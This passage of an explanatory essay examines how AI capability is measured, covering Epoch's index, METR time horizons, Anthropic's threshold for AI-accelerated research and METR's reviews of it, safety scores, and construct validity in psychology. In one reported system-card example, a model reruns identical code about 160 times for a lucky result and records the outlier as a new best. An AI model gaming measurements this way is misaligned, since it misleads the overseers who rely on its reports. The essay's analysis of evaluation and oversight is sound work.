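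People's impressions of the models don't settle the matter either. When Ho and colleagues included older data, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was nearly twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the early data are too sparse, or that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later step feel smaller. The forum post's author thinks the formula mostly determines the sizes of the steps.

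METR's time horizon has a natural unit, hours, but that doesn't make it a natural scale of capability. The horizon rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6. If hours measured capability directly, this one upgrade would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined. Taking the logarithm avoids this odd result but changes the shape of the trend. When Epoch launched the ECI, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. On that conversion, a gain of 15 points a year is linear growth in the ECI but exponential growth in the time horizon, which increases about eightfold each year.

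Defenders of the acceleration claim can reply that halving the points above 128 is less reasonable than other changes of scale, because the only reason to do it is to make the acceleration disappear. A smooth change of scale would affect the growth rates just before and just after April 2024 by almost the same factor, so it couldn't remove a sudden break. This is a good reply if the break was sudden. However, Epoch found that several gradually accelerating curves predicted the results nearly as well as two straight lines, and a smooth change of scale can straighten a gradual curve.

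The other reply is that different measures show faster progress at about the same time, which would be unlikely if each scale were distorted in its own way. But the measures aren't fully independent. Epoch's mathematics index relies partly on MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and a mock version of the AIME competition, all of which also contribute to the ECI. METR's tasks provide better support, although Epoch AI found that progress on them accelerated by only 40%, in October 2024, compared with 90% on the ECI, in April 2024.

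The forum post's author suggests that even the agreement between METR's horizons and the ECI could come from a shared flaw. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the areas where reasoning models do best. In the author's analysis, these newer benchmarks had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, so they separated models more sharply. METR's suite similarly combines very short software tasks with longer ones. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady improvement would look faster once models reached them.

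The author calls this evidence far from conclusive, because the newer benchmarks may be better at telling models apart. If so, the formula correctly allows for their steeper slopes. Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that developers were training for particular benchmarks. Models seemed slightly more capable on benchmarks that leading developers had reported than on others, but the difference equaled only about two and a half months of progress and could easily have been due to chance.

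The agreement therefore supports a narrower claim, that the best models have been improving faster since 2024 at mathematics and programming tasks with checkable answers. Epoch warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check. The claim that AI as a whole is improving nearly twice as fast is much less certain, because it depends on which abilities count and on treating ECI points as equal steps in ability. Using the same test throughout would avoid having to join old benchmarks to new ones, provided the test was neither too easy nor too hard for any of the leading models. WeirdML V2 is the closest to this among Epoch's four measures, but it would need more results from models released before late 2024.

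## How do capability metrics decide what counts as safe?

Anthropic uses its version of Epoch's index to help judge whether its models can greatly speed up AI research. That ability is a capability threshold, a level at which a developer's safety policy or a law calls for further measures. Anthropic worries that each model could help researchers build the next one sooner, so that dangerous abilities, for example in weapons development, arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

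Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, gives two ways to cross the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in AI's overall capabilities, provided that automated research is plausibly a substantial cause and further acceleration seems likely.

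In the policy's example of doubling, computing power grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Two normal years give an 81-fold gain, so a developer that achieves that in one year has doubled its rate of progress. A reader who took "double" to mean twice the usual gain might have expected 18-fold.

Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy recommends that every developer with such a model make a strong argument that even users backed by powerful states couldn't use it to cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic says it can't commit to this alone. It promises to delay development until it can make the argument, but only while it has a clear lead over its competitors or strong evidence that they all meet a similar standard. It also promises an outside review of its risk report if the public version omits too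 much for readers to judge the risk.

### What "double" depends on

Whether progress has doubled depends on the index, the baseline and how Anthropic identifies the cause. The policy's definition doesn't specify an index, but Anthropic uses the AECI, its variant of the Epoch index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic uses the benchmarks its staff regularly track, but says in the Claude Mythos Preview system card (its report on the model's safety tests) that its greatest uncertainty is about which ones to include. An index with a large share of coding tests would be better for forecasting AI research than for measuring general capabilities.

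The baseline has changed several times. An early version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used the average rate of progress from 2018 to early 2024, measured in effective training compute. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, compared progress with the rate Anthropic would expect if AI weren't contributing significantly to research. The July version kept that comparison and added that progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest rate Anthropic saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much.

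The second comparison can reverse the answer. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year. New ideas have become harder to find, so it would now rise by only 6 without AI, but with AI's help it rises by 13. That is more than twice the rate without AI, which meets the April test, but only 1.3 times the old rate, which fails the July test.

Anthropic changed the test on the grounds that a steady overall pace doesn't suggest a runaway feedback loop, because other factors may keep cancelling out AI's contribution. That is reasonable if the aim is to detect a loop that has already begun. Someone who wants an earlier warning might prefer the April test, because the cancelling factors could disappear, for example when a new data centre opens. The July test also requires that further acceleration seem likely, while the April test required only that it be possible.

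### Why Mythos Preview stayed below the threshold

Anthropic first applied this measurement to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It fitted two straight lines to the scores of models that had each set a new high on the AECI, one for earlier models and one for later ones, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. This method requires choosing where the first line ends. Anthropic tried three places, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. Anthropic warned that there were few data points and that few benchmarks were hard enough to place the new model precisely.

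It nevertheless judged that Mythos Preview hadn't crossed the threshold and gave four reasons why the steeper slope didn't show that AI had doubled the rate of progress.

One piece of evidence Anthropic gave was that the gains it could identify came from human research. It interviewed the people involved, who said that the AI models available at the time hadn't helped significantly. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the research was confidential. Outside reviewers received more detail.

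Anthropic also pointed out that the slope reflects the work that went into building Mythos Preview. If AI did speed up that work, earlier models did it. This is a good reason not to attribute the acceleration to Mythos Preview, but it also means that the index can detect a model's effect on research only after researchers have used the model to build others.

The third reason was that higher productivity doesn't speed up progress by the same amount. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and Anthropic estimated that doubling the rate of progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger.

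Finally, Anthropic followed up several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution on its own, and found each contribution smaller than it first seemed, or different. Anthropic acknowledges a selection bias, because it concentrated on positive claims. Nobody checked as carefully for contributions that staff had overlooked.

The main reason was that Anthropic's staff had used the model extensively, and it didn't seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, made this judgement from conversations with employees and observations of their work. The system card supports it with examples of the model's failures. In one, the model reran identical code about 160 times in search of a lucky measurement and recorded an outlier as a new best.

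Anthropic relied on judgement partly because its tests were no longer informative. It had used a set of automated research tasks to rule out dangerous ability, reasoning that a model that failed them couldn't speed up research much. Mythos Preview beat the top human thresholds on all of them. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model.

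METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report's staff survey was small and its questions were coarse, and METR's own research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. METR also thought the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before being able to do all of it.

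Anthropic later made similar judgements. It described Mythos 5, released in June, as on the expected trendline, and in September it still rated Mythos 5.1's ability to automate research as low risk.

### Just under two

By August 2026 Anthropic's own estimate was close to the threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public version of its August risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

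A reader who saw only the public sentence would have learned which side of the threshold Anthropic thought it was on, but not how close. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

METR published this review in November alongside the results of a larger investigation. Its staff had spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

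METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. The summary also reports that the estimate from the AECI depends on the analysis used.

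| Analysis of the AECI | Recent growth relative to earlier growth |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

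The estimate also depends on whether the analysis includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz thinks this reading no longer holds once recent internal models are added, which raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Internal models belong in the calculation because the policy is about how fast Anthropic can develop AI, but outsiders can't test them.

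METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it was very unsure. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one, since the threshold exists because of fast progress. But the public has to trust METR on the part of the judgement that depends least on the index.

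In the same week, Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes the statement and argues that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and didn't see the redacted evidence.

Anthropic and Cotra also make very different estimates of how much AI must speed up researchers to double the pace of progress. Cotra reasons that progress comes from more computing as well as new algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. If researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Good ideas then run out sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's April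 estimate implies about 40 times.

Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff now informally estimate their uplift at about 12-fold. If progress rises as a fixed power of the uplift, that makes progress about 1.6 times as fast on Anthropic's figure and 2.1 times as fast on Cotra's, so the company is below the threshold on the first figure and above it on the second. The size of the uplift is also uncertain. Kwa (2026) inferred that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output from an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's contributors merge each day. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good as the old, and some colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

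Better data would narrow these disagreements, but someone would still have to decide what to do while the answer is uncertain. The policy treats the threshold as met if Anthropic determines that it is. With an estimate of 1.9 and an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, the company can reasonably say it hasn't determined this. If the policy instead treated the threshold as met until Anthropic could rule it out, the same numbers would count as meeting it. The October 2024 version was closer to this rule, since it required an affirmative case that models were far enough from its thresholds. The choice between these rules depends on whether a false alarm or a missed warning would be worse, which is a question of inductive risk.

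The other way to meet the threshold, replacing all of Anthropic's researchers, is less disputed. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and thought it was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

### The most a model could do

Evaluators who test for dangerous abilities usually want to know the most a system could do, while buyers want to know what it will do in ordinary use. In one of Anthropic's research tasks, a model has to make a piece of low-level code run faster. Claude Opus 4.6 made the code 190 times as fast with standard supporting software and 427 times as fast with experimental software. Anthropic treats a 200-fold speed-up as equivalent to 8 hours of human work and a 300-fold one as equivalent to 40 hours, so the same model falls below the 8-hour mark or well above the 40-hour mark,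 depending on the supporting software.

A customer who will use the standard software should go by the 190 figure. A safety evaluator should care more about the 427 figure, because someone who wants to misuse the model can build better software for it. If the evaluator tests too weakly, a dangerous model may look safe, and the developer may release it. A test of maximum ability misses fewer dangers but risks false alarms. A test of ordinary use is less likely to overstate what a buyer will get, but it may miss what an expert could get out of the model.

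Overestimating a model's danger also does harm. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and gave priority to organizations that would use it to secure their own software. If the danger had been exaggerated, defenders at other organizations would have gone without a useful tool for no good reason.

"The most a model could do" also depends on who is trying. In 2024 Anthropic dropped its policy's rule of thumb of spending 1% of a model's training compute on drawing out its abilities, and began requiring testers to match the effort they expected from potential adversaries. How hard adversaries will try is partly a factual question, but a developer also has to choose which adversaries to plan for. For new biological and chemical weapons, the current policy considers a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. The test would be much less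 demanding if it assumed a solitary amateur, and more demanding if it assumed a large state weapons programme.

Even determined testers can miss a model's best performance. Anthropic asked its models to turn a set of crashes in the web browser Firefox into working attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better when Anthropic removed the two most exploitable bugs, so a tester who ran only the original version would have underestimated the model. Anthropic hypothesizes that Sonnet had recognized the two bugs as promising, failed to exploit them and neglected the others.

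A single test can both understate and overstate what a model can do. On a simulated corporate network, outside testers found that Mythos Preview could complete an attack that would take an expert more than ten hours. They called their results a lower bound because the model kept improving when allowed more tokens. But the network had no active defenders, so the result may overstate what the model could do to a well-protected company.

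### Safety scores

Companies also publish scores meant to measure safety itself, such as how often a model lies or agrees to a harmful request. Even an accurate score may reveal little about total risk. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model to date, meaning the one that behaved most nearly as intended, on almost every dimension it could measure. It also said the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. It compared the model to a mountain guide whose skill leads clients to hire them for more dangerous climbs.

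If a new model misbehaves half as often per task, but people give it ten times as many tasks, incidents rise fivefold. They also become more serious if people trust the model with more important systems. A per-task misbehaviour rate is useful for comparing how two models behave on the same task, but a regulator may care more about the expected harm from all use of a model.

A safety score can also rise simply because a model has become more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues calculated a general capability score for dozens of models from ordinary benchmarks, then correlated it with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. The correlation was roughly 0.8 for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, and for TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. More capable models looked much less safe on WMDP, which tests knowledge useful for making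 weapons and counts knowing less as safer. Most tests of social bias were less closely related to capability.

The researchers worried that a developer could train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress in safety, which they called safetywashing. They wanted safety research to aim at improvements that don't come automatically with capability. That makes sense when deciding what research to fund, since developers will pursue capability anyway, but it is a poor reason for a patient to disregard the scores. A model that gives fewer false answers about medicine is safer to consult, even if it improved only because it knows more. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and correlations between capability and safety scores can change with the models included.

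In 2026, Truong, Koyejo and colleagues and the BenchMIRT study found that scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, and WildJailbreak, a test of resistance to harmful requests, also reflect other abilities.

On BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, good reading comprehension can raise a model's average score enough to hide frequent guessing. The questions are about short texts, such as one in which a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old try new software. In one version, the text doesn't say who struggled, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. In another, the text says that the younger person struggled, and a model can get the answer wrong because of prejudice or because it misreads the text. Suppose model A gets 95% of the first kind right and 60% of the second, while model B gets 75% and 95%. B has the higher average, 85% to 77.5%, but it guesses more often when the text gives no answer, which is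 when stereotypes can most easily affect its answers.

A model can also score as safe because it failed to understand a disguised harmful request. For example, someone might hide a request for a poison recipe inside a long fictional scenario. A weak model that loses track of the scenario and writes something harmless may get the same score as a model that understood the request and refused. The weak model's score doesn't predict how a more capable successor would respond.

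The scores can still be useful despite these two problems. An office that needs a model to answer fairly and correctly may be happy with an average that rewards both. But if the developer calls the average a bias score, a buyer can't tell whether a better score means a new model is less prejudiced or better at reading.

### Benchmarks with the force of standards

These scores gain influence when governments and companies treat them as standards. Abdu and Jacobs argue that AI evaluations borrow the authority of formal standards. A formal standard for a bicycle helmet, for example, usually comes from a committee that consults manufacturers and safety experts, publishes drafts and revises the result. A small group of researchers can write an AI benchmark in a few months without any of these steps. But once the benchmark has a name, a scoring rule and a pass mark, it looks much like the helmet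 standard, and readers may assume a similar process produced it.

Under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks can help decide whether a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk. A model does if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act says evaluators should assess using methods that include benchmarks. Under a simpler test, a model is presumed to have these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. If no settled standard exists, whoever writes the most widely used test can influence what the law requires.

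California's SB 53 relies more on companies' own rules. Large developers must publish how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they take account of national and international standards and industry best practice. The state can fine a developer that doesn't follow its own published framework. A company's own threshold can therefore become a legal obligation, although a company that chooses a lenient one has less to comply with. Anthropic meets such requirements through separate documents, so the research threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy isn't automatically the one that California enforces.

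A benchmark sometimes deserves the authority it gains when regulators adopt it. A regulator who must act this year can't wait five years for a committee to write a standard, and the models it covers would be obsolete by then. A well-made benchmark may be the best evidence available. But once a pass mark appears in a law, people may stop asking who set it and for what purpose.

### Why use a number at all?

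Given all these choices, a developer could abandon numerical thresholds and judge each model on all the evidence. Anthropic's policy has moved partly in this direction. The company now asks for strong arguments that a model is safe instead of specifying safeguards for each level of ability in advance, and it acknowledges that people may disagree about what makes a good argument.

The argument for numerical thresholds is that they commit a developer in advance and let others check whether it has kept its word. A company that has spent a fortune on a model has a strong incentive to judge it safe, and a threshold set beforehand makes it harder to adjust the standard to suit the result. If the policy had said only "dramatic acceleration", METR and Cotra could have said that progress was fast, but not that it was close to Anthropic's limit or past it. The factor of two also revealed the gap between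 the public and private versions of the August report.

There is no scientific reason to set the threshold at exactly two. Anthropic says it wants the threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop, before the acceleration becomes extreme, and 1.8 or 2.5 could have served the same purpose. This arbitrariness is tolerable, as it is for a speed limit. Drivers can know when they are exceeding 50 kilometres an hour, even if 48 would be an equally natural limit.

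But a speed limit works because everyone agrees how to measure speed. Anthropic's policy fixes the factor of two and lets the company choose the index, the benchmarks in it and the point at which the earlier trend ends. Anthropic also changed the definition in April and July 2026, as its own estimates approached the threshold. It gave its reasons publicly and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and the objection about a steady pace is serious. Still, the July revision made the threshold harder to meet, and a limit constrains a developer much less if the developer can revise it when close to reaching it.

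## What must a score show before it can be called a measure of capability?

A driver can check a speedometer by timing the car over a measured kilometre, but evaluators can't check a benchmark this way because nobody can observe a model's "reasoning" or "research ability" apart from the tasks meant to reveal it. Psychologists have the same difficulty with anxiety and intelligence. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) described a method for dealing with it called construct validation.

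### How psychologists test a test

A test needs construct validation when someone claims that its score measures an underlying quality that no single outcome or set of tasks fully defines. A test used only to predict a particular outcome does not. For example, an employer who gives applicants a puzzle with wooden blocks may not care what the puzzle measures, and needs only a correlation between puzzle scores and later job performance. Similarly, a firm that uses a benchmark only to predict customer complaints needs to show only that the scores predict complaints. If the firm calls the same benchmark a test of reasoning, it is also claiming that the scores measure an underlying quality, and that claim needs construct validation.

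Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would have more reason to sweat. Researchers can decide between these explanations by looking for results that would fit one but not the other. In the example, the scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is (0.45) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with career aims or social class. Anxiety is therefore a much better explanation than ambition.

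Evaluators can look for the same kinds of evidence about a benchmark called "mathematical reasoning". Models trained heavily on mathematics should outscore similar models without that training. Scores should correlate more strongly with scores on other mathematics tests than with scores on spelling tests. If the benchmark's developer believes that all the questions test a single ability, models that do well on some of them should tend to do well on the rest. Evaluators can also study the models' errors. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a low score on a mathematics test means something different if students often misread the questions. BBQ scores similarly reflect reading comprehension in part.

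Coaching provides another check, which may be the most important one for AI because developers coach their models so intensively. When coaching raises a pupil's test score, the test is responding to a real improvement if the pupil's schoolwork also gets better, but is a poor measure of what the pupil can do if only the score rises. An evaluator could similarly check whether a model that has improved on a mathematics benchmark has also improved at mathematics that no benchmark covers.

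Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to estimate how far a test measures a construct instead of declaring it valid. Squaring the correlation between two tests gives the share of variation in scores that they have in common. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test has a correlation of 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% of the reliable variation in creativity scores does not reflect creativity. If the test also has a correlation of 0.60 with success at a practical problem that requires creativity, 36% is a tentative lower limit for the share that does. The true share would be between 36% and 84%. But someone who thinks a creative person has to know a lot would see no reason to subtract the 16%.

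Definitions matter even more when people disagree about them. Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. Suppose one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean attacking people, while another includes hostility that a person represses. Evidence that a test detects repressed hostility will persuade the second psychologist that the test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't. Neither has misread the data, and more data won't resolve their disagreement.

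Psychology's record is a reason not to expect too much from the method. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's recommendations, so nobody knows how valid many popular psychological measures are.

### Do a test's consequences count?

The psychologist Samuel Messick wanted validation to cover what people do with scores as well as what the scores mean. In *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment* (1979), he treated whether a test measures what people take it to measure as a scientific question, and whether they should use it for a given purpose as a separate, ethical one. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1994), he made both part of validity, which became an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores and the actions based on them. That judgement includes the social consequences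 of testing. The subtitle of *Consequences of Test Interpretation and Use* (1998) refers to a "fusion of validity and values".

Borsboom, a Dutch psychologist, thinks this makes validity far too complicated. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. An intelligence test, for example, is valid if intelligence exists and differences in intelligence produce differences in scores. A chapter of Borsboom's dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, argues that Messick confused validity with validation. Validity is a property that a test either has or lacks, whatever anyone judges, while validation is the work of finding out whether a test is valid, which can be long and messy.

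The disagreement is partly about where politics belongs. Borsboom and Wijsen (2016) titled their contribution *Frankenstein's validity monster: the value of keeping politics and science separated*. Shepard (2016) defends including important aspects of test use and replies that a simple definition shouldn't be an end in itself. Validation amounts to testing a theory, so we should expect it to be complex.

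Ordinary measurement gives Borsboom's side a good argument. A thermometer doesn't become less accurate because a factory owner uses it to find out how much heat the workers can stand. If a benchmark's validity depended on its social effects, two people who disagreed about whether AI should replace clerks might also have to disagree about whether the benchmark measures clerical skill.

In practice, the two sides agree more than their definitions suggest. Suppose a health ministry rejects an AI model because of a low score on a test of medical knowledge, and patients in remote areas lose their only source of medical advice. Perhaps the test's convoluted English lowered the score, and the model would have answered the same questions correctly in plainer wording. Messick would call this a measurement problem, and Borsboom could accept the bad outcome as a clue that the test was measuring the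 wrong thing. Or the low score may have been accurate, but patients were still better off with the model than with nothing. Messick classes harm that follows from an accurate score as a problem of social policy. The two sides still disagree about whether the people who validate a test should have to examine such harms before they call its use valid.

Borsboom's definition seems better for saying what a benchmark measures, because people with different politics can use it together. Messick's is better for reminding us to examine how people will use the score. But Borsboom's definition still leaves a choice about purposes, since a good arithmetic test and a good proof-writing test can both satisfy it and it gives no reason to prefer either.

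The condition that the attribute exist is also hard to meet in AI. If nothing inside a model corresponds to "general capability", then on Borsboom's view it makes no sense to ask whether a test of general capability is valid. OpenAI avoids this problem if it presents a GDPval win rate as a summary of graders' preferences on a list of tasks, but not if it presents the win rate as the effect of some underlying economic ability.

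### From a word to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply this tradition to generative AI. They adapt a framework by Adcock and Collier that separates four levels of measurement. The background concept is everything people mean by a word. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, including the observable signs an evaluator will look for. The measurement instruments are the means of recording those signs, such as questions, grader instructions and scoring rules. The measurements are the resulting numbers.

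Wallach and colleagues use mathematical reasoning as one of their examples. The table applies the four levels to mathematical ability, with some invented details.

| Level | What it could contain | Where purposes enter |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Calculating quickly, solving set problems, proving theorems, explaining a method to a child | Teachers and research mathematicians would mention different abilities |
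| Systematised concept | "Gets the right final answer to competition problems", or "writes proofs without false steps" | The evaluator decides which ability matters for the decision at hand |
| Measurement instruments | A set of problems, an answer key and a marking program | Someone decides whether to allow a calculator, and whether a lucky answer earns a mark |
| Measurements | 83% for one model and 79% for another | The stakes determine how much evidence a user should demand before relying on the scores |

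Purposes have the most influence on the systematised concept. A company that wants a tutor for ten-year-olds needs a model that explains each step clearly, while a laboratory that wants new theorems may accept a clumsy explanation. Existing benchmarks differ in this way. According to Wallach and colleagues, the benchmark MATH starts from a definition related to "problem-solving abilities", while FrontierMath's refers to AI's potential contributions to mathematical research. A model could do well on MATH and badly on FrontierMath even if neither test is faulty.

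AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instruments, which hides the choice of definition. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two tests of whether language models stereotype people. The crowdworkers involved in both tests had only a broad definition of a stereotype. Some might count a factually true generalization about a group as a stereotype and others might not, so the data could mix several unwritten definitions.

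Writing out the definition also lets more people take part. Few teachers could find a flaw in a marking program, but any of them could object to a definition of mathematical ability that ignores explanation. In another of Wallach and colleagues' examples, an evaluator wants to count demeaning statements about social groups. An engineer could easily leave calling people with disabilities "inspirational" out of the definition, and people with disabilities might point out that it should be included.

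Once the definition is explicit, evaluators can test the instruments against it. Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of validity to examine. Most correspond to evidence that Cronbach and Meehl asked for, and the last, consequential validity, comes from Messick, although he didn't want it treated as a separate type. One check exposed a weakness in mathematics benchmarks by finding that some models' scores were related to how often particular numbers appeared in their training data. That frequency shouldn't matter to a model that can reason about numbers, whichever definition of mathematical reasoning the evaluator uses.

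### How often do benchmark designers check?

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks to assess how well their designers had dealt with these questions. The review began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and an AI model removed papers that clearly didn't qualify, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts then chose the final 445 and answered a fixed list of questions about each, covering the ability it was meant to test, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

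| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks whose papers defined the ability | 78.2% |
| Definitions that were contested | 47.8% |
| Benchmarks whose papers gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Benchmarks whose papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

About 22% of the benchmarks had no definition. If slightly over half of the existing definitions were widely agreed, only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. Almost 47% came with no evidence of validity. The 53% counted as having evidence may be too high, because the reviewers included cases in which designers merely suggested that their test captured users' intentions better than earlier ones.

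These percentages are approximate, since most papers had one main reviewer. When two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Still, the shortage of statistical tests is too large to be explained by disagreement between reviewers. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review, including many that appear in developers' announcements.

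Benchmark designers can fix a missing definition by writing one, but they can't settle what a contested concept means by writing a definition, collecting evidence or adding error bars. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example of such a concept. Designers can only say which meaning their test uses, and readers who care about another meaning will need another test.

Bean and colleagues also show how people can claim too much for a good test. GSM8K is a set of word problems in primary-school arithmetic. They consider it a generally valid test of that skill, although models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because the models had seen some of the originals in training. They are more doubtful about treating GSM8K as a test of logical reasoning, since its problems also require reading comprehension and its designers didn't show how the two skills contribute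 to the score. Another example is AIME, a competition whose problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy because students can't use calculators. A high score therefore doesn't predict how well a model will do with harder arithmetic.

"General" ability is the broadest capability that people claim to measure. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, compare general benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to show everything in the world. After a Carrot Room and a hall of tall things, the Muppet Grover reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside. Raji and colleagues object in particular to treating ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as a test of "visual understanding", and GLUE, a group of language tasks, as a test of "language understanding". Any such collection is finite and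 reflects the setting in which people made it. They criticize how people describe these benchmarks but don't deny that the benchmarks are useful.

Cronbach and Meehl distinguish several ways to validate a test. One is to define the full range of relevant tasks and take a fair sample from it. A designer can do this for two-digit addition problems, but nobody can list every task that involves understanding language.

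A defender of general benchmarks could instead rely on correlations. If models that are better at coding also tend to be better at law and chemistry, a common ability might explain all three, as intelligence researchers have argued about people. This hypothesis is reasonable and would justify some predictions about untested subjects. But the same pattern could appear if developers train their models to improve on many popular benchmarks at once. METR's far shorter time horizons for operating a computer by sight also suggest that the pattern need not extend to very different work.

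### One set of answers, several abilities

Evaluators can agree on the tasks and the correct answers and still disagree about what the results show. Jo and Wilson's 2026 *Position* paper on theories of capability compares several possible assumptions about how ability produces answers. The simplest theory treats ability as the average share of questions that a model gets right, apart from random error. Item response theory, which resembles the method behind Epoch's index, also accounts for how hard each question is. Other theories divide ability into separate skills and specify which skills each question needs.

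Jo and Wilson tested seven open language models on eight tasks, including identifying sarcasm, recommending films and sorting words into categories. They used several phrasings of each question and analysed the same results under four theories. The simple average and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order, but sometimes assessed a single model differently. One Qwen model was equally accurate at sorting words and identifying sarcasm, but item response theory gave it a lower ability score for sarcasm because the word-sorting questions were harder.

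The theories that separate skills differed more. The models did badly at recommending films and comparatively well at identifying sarcasm. Under one theory, the only possible explanation for the poor film recommendations was weak social reasoning. Another theory included a further skill, knowledge of the world, and attributed more of the errors to it. It therefore gave markedly higher estimates of social reasoning from the same answers.

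Part of this disagreement is factual. If the models lack world knowledge, giving them facts about the films should improve their recommendations, and an evaluator can test this. But the theories are also useful for different purposes, and Jo and Wilson don't think any one is best for all of them. A company that will give a model the same mixture of tasks as the benchmark needs only the average score. A developer who wants to know what to fix needs estimates of the separate skills, even though these require stronger assumptions.

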